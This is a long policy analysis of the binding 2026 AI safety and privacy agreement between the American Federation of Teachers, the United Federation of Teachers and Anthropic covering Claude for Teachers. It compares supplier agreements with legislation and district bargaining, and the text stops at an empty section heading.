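# Teachers' unions bargaining directly with an AI company: the 2026 AFT and UFT agreement with Anthropic as a labor model

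## What the teachers' unions and Anthropic signed

On 10 November 2026 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a national union, and its New York City affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers (UFT), announced a legally binding agreement with Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. The agreement governs how Anthropic's education products handle data and what safeguards they have. Unions ordinarily negotiate with their members' employers, but Anthropic does not employ the teachers in these unions, and no law obliged it to negotiate with them. Anthropic signed a template called the AI Safety and Privacy Standard for Schools (the Standard), which Microsoft had signed two months earlier and which the AFT wants the whole industry to adopt.

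### The unions, the company and the product

The AFT has 1.875 million members and the UFT about 200,000, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions, Anthropic sign binding AI safety and privacy pact for schools* (2026), which relays the AFT's press release. Besides working schoolteachers, the AFT's members include university staff, public employees and nurses, and the UFT's include retired teachers, classroom assistants and school counselors.

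Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers in July 2026. It gives verified K-12 educators in the United States free access to Claude's premium features, along with teaching tools and curricula that match the academic standards of all 50 states. Anthropic says a teacher can ask for a lesson plan, have it adapted for students at different levels, or have Claude repeat a task every school day, such as reading that day's short end-of-lesson quizzes, with names removed, and adjusting the next day's plan. Anthropic restricts Claude to adults, so students do not use the product, and their data reaches it mainly through what teachers choose to enter.

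### The three commitments

In the announcement, the unions summarized the contract as three commitments. First, Anthropic may use student data only for authorized educational purposes and may never sell it or use it for targeted advertising, and schools control how long the company keeps the data and when it deletes it. Second, Anthropic's products must include safeguards designed for schools, while educators remain responsible for instruction and other consequential decisions about students. Third, the company must explain its products in plain language to schools, teachers and families, including what data the products collect, their known weaknesses and the protections in place.

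The contract, published as the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), has ten principles. The first, which the short version omits, forbids Anthropic from training or improving any AI model on data from students or educators, with one narrow exception for safety and security. This is arguably the most valuable promise in the document for teachers, since it covers their lesson plans and prompts as well as their students' work. It was also the easiest one for Anthropic to make on this product, because the company had already promised in its July launch post never to train models on Claude for Teachers conversations.

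AFT president Randi Weingarten presented the agreement as a substitute for missing law, reached "in the almost total absence of federal and state AI regulation", and said the union still wants the standard in statute. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions sign binding AI safety and privacy agreement with Anthropic* (2026) also quotes her as saying that the contract helps ensure that technology "can never replace human judgment, relationships or responsibility". UFT president Michael Mulgrew said that unions were holding AI companies to account because the federal government had not stepped in. Elizabeth Kelly, who heads Anthropic's beneficial deployments team, said the company's work with teachers "is only possible if teachers, students and school systems trust us", and that the company would build on the agreements in its education work worldwide.

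All of this comes from the parties, and the AFT's description of the result is the most favorable one available. The AFT (2026) announced that the agreement makes the standards "enforceable in thousands of U.S. K-12 schools". The trade newspaper Education Week used weaker wording in its summary of *Anthropic Agrees to Protections for Teachers Who Use Claude* (Sparks, 2026), which says the company "will allow districts more contract protections". Districts are the local public bodies that run schools, employ teachers and buy technology in most of the United States.

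### The two federal laws in the background

Two federal laws already cover some of the same issues. FERPA, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974, gives parents, and students once they turn 18, the right to see and correct school records. It also generally bars schools that receive federal money from releasing identifiable records without consent. COPPA, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, requires commercial websites and online services to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. The Standard requires compliance with both laws, and where its own protections are stronger, they apply as far as the law permits.

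Weingarten complains that FERPA "never envisioned the advent of AI", and an episode in the summer of 2026 partly supports her. Anthropic's launch post for Claude for Teachers originally included examples of teachers using it to analyze student data. On 28 August the company rewrote them to refer to de-identified data and explained that teachers need authorization from their school or district before using identifiable student information. Sparks (2026) wrote in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* that teachers who uploaded student work might otherwise violate FERPA. The law therefore did apply to Claude for Teachers, but Anthropic took six weeks to make clear to the teachers using it what that meant for them. COPPA matters less for Claude for Teachers, which has no child users, than for products that pupils log into themselves.

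### How this differs from collective bargaining

In collective bargaining, a union negotiates with the employer of the people it represents, usually over pay, hours and working conditions. The UFT routinely does this with New York City's school system. The AFT calls the UFT the "sole bargaining agent" for most of the nonsupervisory educators in the city's public schools, which means the school system must negotiate those subjects with the UFT and not with a rival union or individual teachers.

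The employer negotiates with its workers' union because it has a legal duty to bargain in good faith. For most private companies, that duty comes from a federal statute, the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. The act exempts state and local government, so public school teachers depend on state law. In New York that is the Taylor Law of 1967, while some states give teachers no right to bargain. An employer with a duty to bargain must meet the union, consider its proposals and hand over relevant information, but it need not agree to anything. If it refuses to negotiate, the union can complain to a labor board, which can order the employer to negotiate.

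A successful negotiation ends in a collective agreement, a contract between the union and the employer that is made and enforced under labor law. It covers everyone in the jobs the union represents, including people who haven't joined the union. If the employer breaks the agreement, the union typically files a grievance, and an arbitrator may decide the case.

Almost none of these bargaining rules apply to Anthropic. The company does not set teachers' pay or hours and cannot discipline them. It had no duty to bargain with the unions, so they could not have taken it to a labor board if it had declined to talk. It signed a vendor agreement, a contract between a union (or a body that a union runs) and a company that supplies technology to the workplace without employing the members. Ordinary contract law governs such an agreement. The company is bound because it consented, and the remedies are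 those provided by the text and the general law. The agreement gives teachers no grievance procedure for complaints about Claude.

In exchange, the unions gained some freedom over which subjects to negotiate. Labor law requires employers to negotiate some subjects but lets them refuse to discuss others, which for a school employer could often include advertising to students or notices to parents. A vendor agreement has no such limit. The three commitments concern students and families at least as much as teachers, and they contain nothing on pay, staffing or workload. The closest to a working condition is the rule that educators keep responsibility for consequential decisions. A union that wants a contract protecting teaching jobs from AI would still have to get it from the employer.

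### From the Academy to the November agreement

The unions and Anthropic had been partners for sixteen months when they announced the agreement.

- 8 July 2025: The AFT and UFT launched the National Academy for AI Instruction (the Academy), a teacher-training body in New York City, with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The three companies fund it with $23 million, according to Education International's *United States* (2025), published by the global federation of education unions.
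- May 2026: Weingarten called in a speech for an enforceable data privacy standard. She also wanted a ban on student-facing AI in elementary schools and on "social companion" chatbots for children under 16.
- 14 July 2026: Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers, the date of the original report in Chalkbeat's *Anthropic unveils Claude for Teachers* (2026). The company said it was working with the AFT to bring its terms into line with "gold standards" that the union was developing.
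- 28 August 2026: Anthropic opened a separate offering for schools and districts, through which they can authorize the use of student records.
- 9 September 2026: The AFT, the UFT and Microsoft announced the Microsoft agreement, the first signature on the Standard, after what the AFT called "months of intense negotiations". Weingarten said that day that talks with Anthropic and OpenAI were still going on.
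- 1 November 2026: The Microsoft terms began to apply to existing contracts for Microsoft products.
- 10 November 2026: The AFT and UFT announced the Anthropic agreement.

In September, before Anthropic had committed to the agreement, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had been working with the AFT "on shaping a gold standard for safety and privacy". The relationship looks more like joint drafting than a union confronting a reluctant employer, which matters when judging how hard the terms were to win.

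### When the parties signed

The announcement date is certain. The signing date is not, and it matters because the contract runs for two years "from the date signed".

The name of the contract file on the AFT's website suggests that the agreement was signed on 22 October 2026, but this is weak evidence because the date may be that of a draft or the day someone prepared the document for signature. *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026) gives 10 November as the day the agreement took effect. The AFT said that Anthropic had committed to the principles before the announcement formally put them into effect. An October signature would fit that statement, but so would the commitment to "these principles" in Claude for Teachers that Weingarten publicly welcomed in July.

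Both signatures on the Microsoft agreement are dated 7 September, two days before the announcement, which shows that the parties can sign before they go public. The AFT's web page for the Anthropic release dates from the afternoon of 9 November, so the two sides had presumably settled the deal by then. The evidence best supports saying that the agreement was public and in effect on 10 November. It may have been signed on 22 October, but that date is unconfirmed.

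The nineteen-day gap changes two deadlines. Anthropic has 90 days from the effective date to make the Standard's protections available to districts that ask for them. That period ends on 20 January 2027 if it starts on 22 October, or on 8 February if it starts on 10 November. The two-year term expires in late October or early November 2028, depending on the same start date, unless both sides renew it in writing.

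### Who is legally bound

The contract's opening pages describe a binding agreement between the Academy and any AI company it engages, and they list neither union as a party. The headline of the AFT's release, which news reports repeated, names the AFT, the UFT and Anthropic as signatories. The company's obligations also apply to its subsidiaries, affiliates, contractors and any other firms that process data for it.

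The Microsoft version, also published as the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), lists two parties, the Academy and Microsoft Corporation. Weingarten signed for the Academy, under her title as president of the AFT, and Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, signed for the company. There is no signature line for the UFT or for Mulgrew. Unless Anthropic's copy differs from the template on this point, the UFT announced a contract that it did not sign. Kelly spoke for Anthropic in the announcement, but it is unconfirmed who signed for the company.

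In practice, the union controls its side of the contract. The AFT (2025) describes the Academy as a "union-led model", and UFT's *AI academy launches* presents it as a joint initiative of the two unions. But legally, the right to enforce the contract belongs primarily to the Academy, which Anthropic helps to fund. The Microsoft agreement also gives the AFT some enforcement rights its own, including the power to revoke a company's participation in the Standard, but gives the UFT none. An AFT local in another state appears to have no standing under either agreement.

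Districts are not parties either. They deal with Anthropic through separate contracts, such as its *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*, which bind the company and the school, district or teacher that accepts them. Under the Microsoft agreement, a district can sue over a breach of the Standard only after the Standard's protections become part of the district's own contract with Microsoft. The AFT says these protections are automatically added to existing Anthropic agreements that cover Claude for Teachers.

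## Choosing between legislation, the school employer and the AI company

A teachers' union that wants rules for AI in schools can lobby for a law, bargain with the district that employs its members, or bargain with the company that supplies the product. A promise not to train models on teachers' lesson plans has to come from the company, while a promise that software won't decide teachers' evaluations has to come from the district. If lawmakers pass a law, it can require both, even from companies and districts that would never have agreed to them.

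| | Legislation | Contract with the district | Agreement with the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Every company or school the statute covers | One employer, for all the jobs the union represents | The company that signs, for the products the text covers |
| How long it takes | A year or more in a state, often far longer in Congress | Months of talks, usually only when the old contract is about to expire | Months, once the company is willing to talk |
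| Who enforces it | Regulators, attorneys general and sometimes families in court | The union, through grievances and arbitration | The union body that signed, and districts that adopt the terms |
| How it fails | The bill stalls, Congress overrides a state law, or regulators don't act | The employer refuses, or state law keeps the subject out of bargaining | The company declines, withdraws, or sells a product outside the definitions |

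Recent cases suggest how long each route takes. *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the Kids Online Safety Act, which would give online platforms a duty of care toward minors, passed the Senate in 2024 but has stalled since its reintroduction in 2025. The UFT's current contract with New York City runs until November 2027, so an AI clause would normally wait until then unless both sides agreed to amend the contract early. Microsoft signed the Standard less than four months after Weingarten's speech of May 2026. That interval slightly understates how long the supplier route takes, because the AFT had been working with Microsoft for more than a year. *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans* (Sparks, 2026) reported that Weingarten was already complaining in May that AI firms were slow to sign up.

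### What the law already required in late 2026

The AFT said in September that it had negotiated "in the absence of any meaningful federal and state rules" on AI in schools. That is roughly right about rules written specifically for AI, but badly overstated about student data, the main subject of the Standard.

FERPA, the federal law on school records, lets a school share identifiable records with a software company without asking parents, on three conditions. The company must perform a service the school would otherwise use its own staff for, the school must keep direct control over how the company uses the records, and the company may use them only for the purpose the school authorized. A company that used those records to train a general-purpose model for its own benefit would find it hard to meet these conditions. FERPA's weakness is enforcement. The law binds schools but not their suppliers,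 the Department of Education enforces it by threatening to withhold federal money, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that families cannot sue under it.

COPPA binds companies directly, but it covers only data from children under 13, so it does not protect older students or teachers. Gioino writes that it does not address how companies train AI models, which is true of the 1998 statute. However, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces COPPA, amended its rules in 2025 and gave most companies until April 2026 to comply. The commission said at the time that a company needs separate parental consent to pass children's personal information to third parties to train AI, because doing so is not integral to an online service.

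State law goes further, and New York's is the most awkward for the unions' argument. Section 2-d of the state's Education Law, passed in 2014, bars school contractors from selling student data or using it for commercial purposes. Its regulations, in force since 2020, count using student data to develop or improve products for students as a commercial purpose. So the UFT's own state had something close to a ban on training AI with student data before ChatGPT was released. The law also protects teachers' and principals' evaluation data, but not their lesson plans or prompts.

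California's Student Online Personal Information Protection Act, also from 2014, forbids operators of school services to sell student information, use it to target advertising, or build student profiles for purposes unrelated to school. But it expressly allows operators to use the information to develop and improve their own services, and an AI company could argue that this covers training. A supplier agreement therefore adds more protection in California than in New York, and in both states it adds the most for teachers' data. Illinois has required written agreements between schools and operators since 2021.

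Rules about AI itself were more limited. Tennessee and Ohio have passed laws that require districts to adopt AI policies but let the districts decide most of the content. Since January 2026, a California law has required companies that offer companion chatbots, which simulate a personal relationship, to tell users they are talking to a machine and to have a protocol for suicidal users. The companies have extra duties toward minors. A presidential order of April 2025 promoted AI in education, and the Department of Education encouraged adoption that July by telling schools they could spend federal grants on AI tools. Neither set safety standards for the products.

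### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Congress and the White House have worked harder to limit state AI laws than to write rules for schools. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. By November Republican lawmakers were circulating new language to block enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he called for a federal bill to replace state AI laws, except those on child safety and on state governments' own purchases of AI.

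Two drafts followed in 2026. The first would have suspended state laws related to AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The second, which Senate negotiators were working on in September, would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, while also overriding state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither was close to passage that autumn. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a "relatively toothless" one about electricity costs.

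The risk these drafts pose to a union depends on how they define terms such as "AI development". That term probably doesn't cover a state law on the confidentiality of school records, but it might well cover one that bans training models on student essays. If a union won such a ban in Albany or Sacramento, federal law could override it a year later.

A contract is probably safer from federal preemption than a state law is. When Congress deregulated the airlines, it barred states from regulating fares and services. But the Supreme Court held in *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995) that passengers could still sue an airline for breaking its own promises, because the state does not impose a company's voluntary commitments. Courts might read a federal AI statute differently, depending on its wording. Still, this is an advantage of bargaining with the AI company, and it is easy to miss when the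 unions emphasize missing rules, because the contract is useful partly as a safeguard in case existing state laws don't last.

### The AFT's May 2026 plan

The AFT did not pick one route. On 27 May 2026 Weingarten presented a ten-point plan at the National Press Club in Washington, and most of it lies beyond the power of any AI company to grant. As listed in the AFT's *10 Point Plan* (2026), the points are:

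1. no screens from pre-kindergarten through second grade, including for online tests, without a compelling reason such as a pupil's special needs;
2. no student-facing AI in elementary school, educator supervision of it after that, and a ban on social companion chatbots for younger teenagers;
3. active, project-based learning in every grade, with accountability systems to match;
4. a foundation in literacy, numeracy and civics;
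5. support for the well-being of students and families;
6. protection of educators' intellectual property and academic freedom;
7. a new safety and privacy standard, with providers that can't meet it kept away from K-12 classrooms;
8. an independent research consortium that the technology industry does not fund;
9. adequate funding for public education;
10. a "tech tax" to pay for the effects of AI on workers and families.

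The seventh point became the Standard. The tax and the funding need legislation. A state or a single district can set the limits on screens and student AI. A labor contract could protect teachers' own materials, though the union also wants stronger federal intellectual property law. Sparks reported that Weingarten told reporters she was not calling for "a ban on AI or a bonfire of Chromebooks". She complained that the industry's influence "basically stops legislatures from doing what they need to do".

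The union kept making this demand after it had a contract. When Microsoft signed in September, Weingarten called the agreement "a very important first step", according to Gioino, and promised to "keep fighting" for state and federal standards, Sparks reported. She repeated the call when Anthropic signed, Modan reported.

### The limits on student AI in New York and Los Angeles

In the first days of September 2026, the two largest school districts in the country restricted students' use of AI. Both restrictions were management decisions rather than terms of a labor contract, and a union can lobby for such decisions like any other interest group.

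On 2 September, New York City announced a ban on all student-facing generative AI from preschool for two-year-olds through eighth grade for the 2026-27 school year. The ban affects nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of the system. Hidalgo (2026) sets out the details in *NYC’s DOE AI Ban?*, written for BetaNYC, a civic technology group. In every grade, the city bans companion chatbots and blocks ChatGPT, Claude and similar services. It has discontinued more than 38 classroom programs or had their AI features switched off. High schools may pilot five vetted tools with at most 50,000 students, under trained educators. Exemptions cover assistive technology, multilingual learners and career programs such as computer science, among others.

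The policy also governs teachers' work. Teachers may use AI to plan lessons, translate and write messages, but not to grade, to decide who is promoted or graduates, or to counsel a student in crisis. On grading, this is stricter than the Microsoft agreement, in which the Academy agrees to teach educators that they must not use automated grading "without human review". That wording leaves room for AI grading that a teacher checks.

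The AFT described the city as "adopting our framework", and the city's policy partly matches it. The ban on individual screens before third grade matches the AFT's first point, but the city went further than the AFT had asked by banning AI through middle school and chatbots at every age. Hidalgo credits parents for the policy. The city's first AI guidelines, in March, restricted nothing, and parents then organized for a moratorium, which a majority of the City Council endorsed. Mulgrew supports the moratorium, and the city has given "union partners" seats on the coalition that will assess it, according to the announcement reproduced by Hetzscholdt (2026), *Mayor Zohran Kwame Mamdani and Schools Chancellor Kamar H. Samuels today announced*. The unions were one of several influences on the policy, and probably not the decisive one.

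In Los Angeles, officials announced on 1 September that software now blocked all generative AI tools on student laptops and tablets. The decision surprised both parents and the elected school board, according to *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026). That morning, the local news site LAist had published *How will LAUSD students use AI?* (Dale, 2026), a guide to how residents could help decide the district's AI rules.

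A school district can impose and lift AI restrictions quickly. Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York blocked it in January 2023 (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). By May 2023 New York's chancellor was ready to "embrace" it, and by August the Los Angeles superintendent was considering a more permissive policy. A clause in a labor contract would have been harder to drop, because the district would have needed the union's consent to change it before the contract expired.

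### AI clauses in teachers' contracts

Weingarten predicted in May that AI would be an issue in "virtually every contract negotiation" in 2026. The clearest example so far is in St. Paul, Minnesota, where the AFT's affiliate had recently added language on AI to its new contract with the district. Sparks does not give the clause's wording but quotes the local's president, Leah Van Dassor, on its purpose. She welcomed AI that makes teachers' jobs faster and easier, "but only as long as people are still making the deep decisions".

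That principle is too broad for an arbitrator to apply. A clause stating that AI shall support human judgment gives a teacher little to file a grievance about, since almost any district could claim to comply. A narrower, hypothetical clause might read: "No evaluation rating, discipline or assignment may rest on the output of software unless the teacher has received the inputs and method and has had an opportunity to contest them." An arbitrator could establish whether the teacher received the inputs and method. A similar clause might require the district to give the union 60 days' notice before introducing an AI tool that changes teachers' duties.

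Unions cannot negotiate contracts of this kind in states such as Texas, which forbids public employers to bargain collectively. They can still lobby, sue and sign agreements with suppliers there, which helps explain why a national union would want an option that does not depend on state labor law.

### Where to take five common problems

Suppose a union's members bring it these complaints in the same month.

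If an AI company may be training its models on student essays, the union should go to the company, because the district cannot see what goes into a training run. The Microsoft agreement's ban on training extends to data already collected and continues after the agreement ends. But the ban covers only products designed mainly for education and used under an agreement with a school body. If a student pastes an essay into a consumer chatbot at home, only legislation could stop the company from training on it.

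*The district wants to rate teachers with an algorithm.* This is an issue for bargaining with the employer. Under the Microsoft agreement, the Academy will teach against uses that include emotional assessment and behavioral surveillance of educators, but the Standard imposes no obligation on a district. In Houston, the local AFT affiliate had no bargaining rights, so it sued the district for rating teachers with a statistical model whose owner kept the code secret. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to go forward because they had no way to check their own scores. The district then settled and agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores remained unverifiable. The case took more than three years and cost more than a contract clause would have.

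If a district says AI assistance lets each teacher handle a larger class, the AI company can do nothing about it, and none of the ten principles in the Microsoft agreement mentions class size. A union could seek a limit in its labor contract, but New York's highest court upheld a ruling in 1974 that districts need not negotiate numerical limits on class size, only the effect on teachers' workload. The UFT's contract has limits anyway, but a 2022 state law offers stronger protection by phasing in caps for New York City of 20 students through third grade, 23 through eighth grade and 25 in high school. Using AI would not exempt a district from caps like these. Lawmakers can also protect the teaching post itself, as California did for community colleges in 2024 by requiring the instructor of record to be a qualified person.

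*Parents and teachers want a minimum age for chatbots.* Here the union needs a statute, because a child turned away by one company can open an account with another, and district filters cover only the school's own devices and network. In the meantime, a company can help by not offering companion features to children. Anthropic already limits Claude to adults, and the Microsoft agreement rules out companion-style features for school users of any age. A union that asks for a statute should first settle on the age limit. The AFT's plan would ban companion chatbots "through age 16", but its September press release uses "under 16", so the two differ on whether the ban covers 16-year-olds.

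When a supplier adds a new feature in the middle of a contract, the right tools are the supplier agreement and the district's purchasing contract. Under the Microsoft agreement, the company must notify the district and provide a way to manage the settings before launching a feature that collects new data, acts on a user's behalf or materially changes how the AI works. Someone in the district then has to read the notice and make a decision, and the union can use its labor contract to get teachers a say in it. A statute would be a poor fit because legislators can't foresee each feature and take too long to respond to one.

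### Whether private agreements weaken the case for law

Fairplay, an advocacy group that campaigns against commercial exploitation of children online, praised the unions in September, but its director, Josh Golin, said they "should never have been in this position in the first place", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI*. Golin wants industry-wide standards that attorneys general can enforce and families can sue over. He thinks the Microsoft agreement leaves schools to carry out and enforce a contract, which is a job for regulators and one that schools are in no position to do. It also does not address whether students should use these products at all, and Fairplay wants a five-year pause.

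Golin also worried that the agreement would "hoodwink policymakers into thinking legislation restricting AI use in schools is not needed". A company's lobbyist could tell a state committee that the industry has already agreed to strict terms with teachers, and busy legislators might then move on to other bills. Amelia Vance, head of the Public Interest Privacy Center, made a related complaint in 2025 about a company pledge on AI education. She wanted "fewer pledges and more proactive action", along with federal checks that companies were telling the truth about their products, Education Week (2025) reported. The Standard is better than a pledge because its signatories can be held to it in court, but that also makes it a more persuasive excuse for not legislating.

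The opposing argument is that a signed standard can serve as a draft bill. Lawyers for a union and a large company have already worked out definitions of student data and training, and a company that has accepted those definitions would find it hard to tell a legislature that they are unworkable. The company may even prefer a law, because it would impose the same costs on its competitors.

There is some evidence on each side of whether voluntary company commitments forestall legislation, but none of it is about this agreement. In October 2014 two organizations, one of them a software trade association, launched the Student Privacy Pledge, in which companies promised not to sell student data or target advertising with it. Several hundred companies eventually signed. A federal student-privacy bill introduced the following year failed, as we would expect if such commitments forestall legislation.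 But many states passed student-privacy laws in the same period, so the pledge did not stop legislation there. Other states used California's statute as their model rather than the pledge, and the governor had signed that statute a week before the pledge appeared.

Hollywood offers a better precedent for the draft-bill argument. In 2023 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA won a contract requiring studios to get an actor's consent to create a digital replica, based on a "reasonably specific description" of its intended use. The union then backed a California law, signed in September 2024, that makes certain replica clauses unenforceable if they lack a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. The wording moved from contract to statute in less than a year. But the contract was with employers and followed a long strike, and the union lobbied hard for the law in a state where it is unusually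 influential.

The 2027 state legislative sessions will be the first real test of the Standard. Golin's fear would gain support if companies cite it in testimony against school AI bills, and the AFT's hope would gain support if bills begin to borrow its definitions. Legislators should borrow selectively. The Microsoft text excludes general-purpose products even when schools license them, allows up to 180 days for deletion, and lets the company leave on 60 days' notice. Legislators do not have to accept such terms, as a union may have to when the company is free to walk away.

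## Getting a company with no duty to bargain to the table

Teachers cannot strike against Anthropic or Microsoft, because they do not work for either company. In New York, the Taylor Law also forbids them to strike against their own school system. The AFT and UFT had to give the companies other reasons to negotiate: access to their members, a public endorsement, influence over what districts buy, and the prospect of criticism. The unions had also accepted money from these companies for the Academy, and critics inside the AFT think this weakened the unions' bargaining position.

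### What the unions could offer or withhold

An AI company that wants teachers to use its product can reach them through the AFT, which runs workshops and lets partner companies post material on Share My Lesson, its website for lesson plans. At a labor conference in January 2024, Weingarten explained the bargain by saying that technology companies had tried to replace teachers, failed, and then "realized to make money, they had to actually work with educators". *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25* (2025), a critical history on a campus labor blog, quotes the remark. The Academy made the AFT's offer to companies much larger, since it aims to train 400,000 educators over five years, about a tenth of the country's teachers.

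In principle, the unions can withhold this access. Under the contract Anthropic signed, a company that cannot meet the Standard is not eligible to serve the Academy. But the AFT has also promised training that favors no company. *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training* (Gecker, 2025) describes an AFT workshop in San Antonio where about 50 teachers tried ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and two tools built for schools. Google does not fund the Academy and had signed nothing. If the union's trainers teach Gemini anyway, Google has less reason to sign. A union could stay neutral and keep its leverage by publishing a rule that any company must sign the Standard to be included in the training.

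An endorsement is worth most to a company that schools do not yet trust. The National Academy for AI Instruction calls the Standard "a seal of excellence" in the contract. The company gets much of the benefit on the day of the announcement, and after that the union's leverage is mainly the threat to withdraw the seal.

Districts buy the software, so a union's influence on purchasing is indirect. The Federation of American Scientists' *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails* argues that purchasing is a good place to set rules, and that buyers who share a standard have more bargaining power. Unions can also turn a purchase into a labor issue. San Francisco's school district signed a contract with OpenAI three weeks before asking its board to approve it. San Francisco Public Press' *School district approves OpenAI contract bypassing board and raising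 student privacy concerns* reports that this worried union leaders who were heading into strike negotiations, where teachers had already raised AI as a threat to jobs.

The law limits this kind of pressure. Federal labor law generally bars private-sector unions from striking or picketing to make one employer stop doing business with another, although leaflets and public criticism are usually lawful. Antitrust law can also apply. In *Connell Construction v. Plumbers* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed an antitrust claim over a union's agreement with a building contractor whose workers the union did not represent. The contractor had agreed to use only subcontractors that had contracts with the union. An agreement on privacy terms for one company's product is very different from the one in *Connell*, but a deal with one AI company to keep its rivals out of schools would be much more similar.

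A union gives up little by criticizing a company, and the AFT criticized its own partners. In May 2026, less than a year after the Academy's launch, Weingarten released a plan that included a tech tax and limits on student AI. More than 250 child-safety experts and groups had called for a moratorium on AI in schools a month earlier, Gioino reported, so the companies already had reason to worry about public opinion. In July 2026, AFT delegates also voted to align members' pension investments with the union's goals. Sparks (2026), in *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities*, reported that Weingarten presented this as protection against an AI bubble, not as a threat to any company. Still, an AI company planning to sell shares would notice pressure from pension investors.

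### How the talks developed

The AFT first dealt with technology companies as a customer. In 2022 it licensed NewsGuard, a tool that rates news sources, and in 2023 it paid for access to GPTZero, which tries to detect AI-written text. Weingarten met Brad Smith of Microsoft in 2023 to discuss a partnership. That December, Microsoft announced partnerships with the AFT and with the AFL-CIO, the labor federation the AFT belongs to. Microsoft also promised to stay neutral when AFL-CIO unions organized workers. The AFT began working with OpenAI after Weingarten met its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2024. "We went to them — they didn't come to us," she told Gecker.

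The unions wrote down their own principles before they asked anyone to sign. In June 2024 a committee of 67 AFT members published "Commonsense Guardrails for Using Advanced Technology in Schools", which the AFT presents as a forerunner of the Standard. In August 2025, a month after the Academy's launch, Weingarten said the union was using the Academy to work out baseline rules for things like data privacy. The AFT had approached only some companies. "We chose carefully," she said in Route Fifty's *Teachers union looks to states and industry for AI regulation* (2025), and she declined to name the ones it had passed over.

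By May 2026 the Academy had what it called "gold standards", but Sparks reported Weingarten as saying that the companies were slow to sign on fully because they would have to change their products. This is the best evidence that the terms burdened the companies. But it comes from one side during the negotiation, and Weingarten had an interest in making the terms look demanding.

When Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers in July, it pledged to align its terms with those standards. The union could not enforce the pledge, but it would have made a later refusal embarrassing. A few days after the launch, Weingarten told the AFT's convention that the union was still negotiating with the firms over privacy and other safeguards.

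The unions and Microsoft announced their agreement on 9 September, about a week after Los Angeles and New York restricted student use of AI. The talks had already lasted months, so the restrictions cannot have started them. The restrictions may have helped conclude the talks by giving Microsoft a reason to reassure other districts, but there is no direct evidence of this.

Anthropic's contract, announced two months later, is still labeled "September 2026, Version 1.0", so the company seems to have signed a text that the unions had largely settled with Microsoft. One of the Standard's definitions also suggests this. It exempts general-purpose products for "productivity, collaboration, communication, search, cloud, development, or workplace-assistance", which is close to a list of Microsoft's business lines, and Anthropic's copy has the same exemption. Microsoft probably asked for it, although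 neither side has confirmed this. If it did, the first company to sign influenced the terms its competitors would receive.

### What the companies wanted

The companies have explained their decisions in general terms. Microsoft's *AI Safety and Privacy Standard Fact Sheet* describes the commitments as principles the company has "long championed". Smith said the agreement needed to "have teeth" so that people could trust the technology. *Anthropic Launches Claude for Teachers* (Langreo, 2026) reports that Drew Bent, Anthropic's education lead, said in July that his team "doesn't have revenue goals" and cares about impact and student learning.

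The evidence for a commercial motive is indirect but fairly strong. Microsoft's money for the AFT is part of a $4 billion initiative that includes giving its AI tools to teachers and students. Anthropic entered the school market late, after OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and a union's approval could set its product apart. Benjamin Riley, who runs the think tank Cognitive Resonance, tried Claude for Teachers and told Langreo that there was "really no differentiator".

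Anthropic also had a problem with districts. It had offered the product directly to teachers, free for a year, and Mark Racine, a former technology leader for Boston's schools, complained that this bypassed the district officials who are supposed to vet such tools. Contract terms that a district can adopt, backed by a teachers' union, partly answer his complaint. Anthropic evidently anticipated the problem, because it made its pledge to the AFT as part of the launch, before his criticism appeared. It had also already promised not to train on teachers' conversations, so the terms required relatively few new concessions. These facts are also consistent with sincere concern for students.

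A union should consider how long the company's reason to cooperate will last. If Anthropic signed to get into schools, it will value the agreement less once it is established there or if it loses interest in the school market.

### Where OpenAI, Google and Meta stand

As of early December 2026, OpenAI had not announced that it had signed an agreement. The latest public news of its talks dates from 9 September, when Weingarten said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both "expressed willingness" to make this kind of agreement. There is no public sign of talks with Google or Meta.

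| Company | Announced contribution to the Academy | Position on the Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $12.5 million | Agreement announced on 9 September 2026 |
| Anthropic | $500,000 | Agreement announced on 10 November 2026 |
| OpenAI | $10 million, of which $2 million is technical resources | In talks in September, no signature announced |
| Google | None | No public sign of talks |
| Meta | None | No public sign of talks |

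The companies that have not signed have other ways into schools. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT for Teachers to more US school districts* describes a privacy agreement covering 16 states, which lets districts there adopt the product without negotiating their own terms. The agreement addresses much of the same sales problem without involving a union. Google has committed $1 billion to AI education and job training, including free access to Gemini for Education for American high schools. Neither company depends on the AFT to reach teachers, so the union may have to make staying outside the Standard less attractive.

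### Who pays for the Academy

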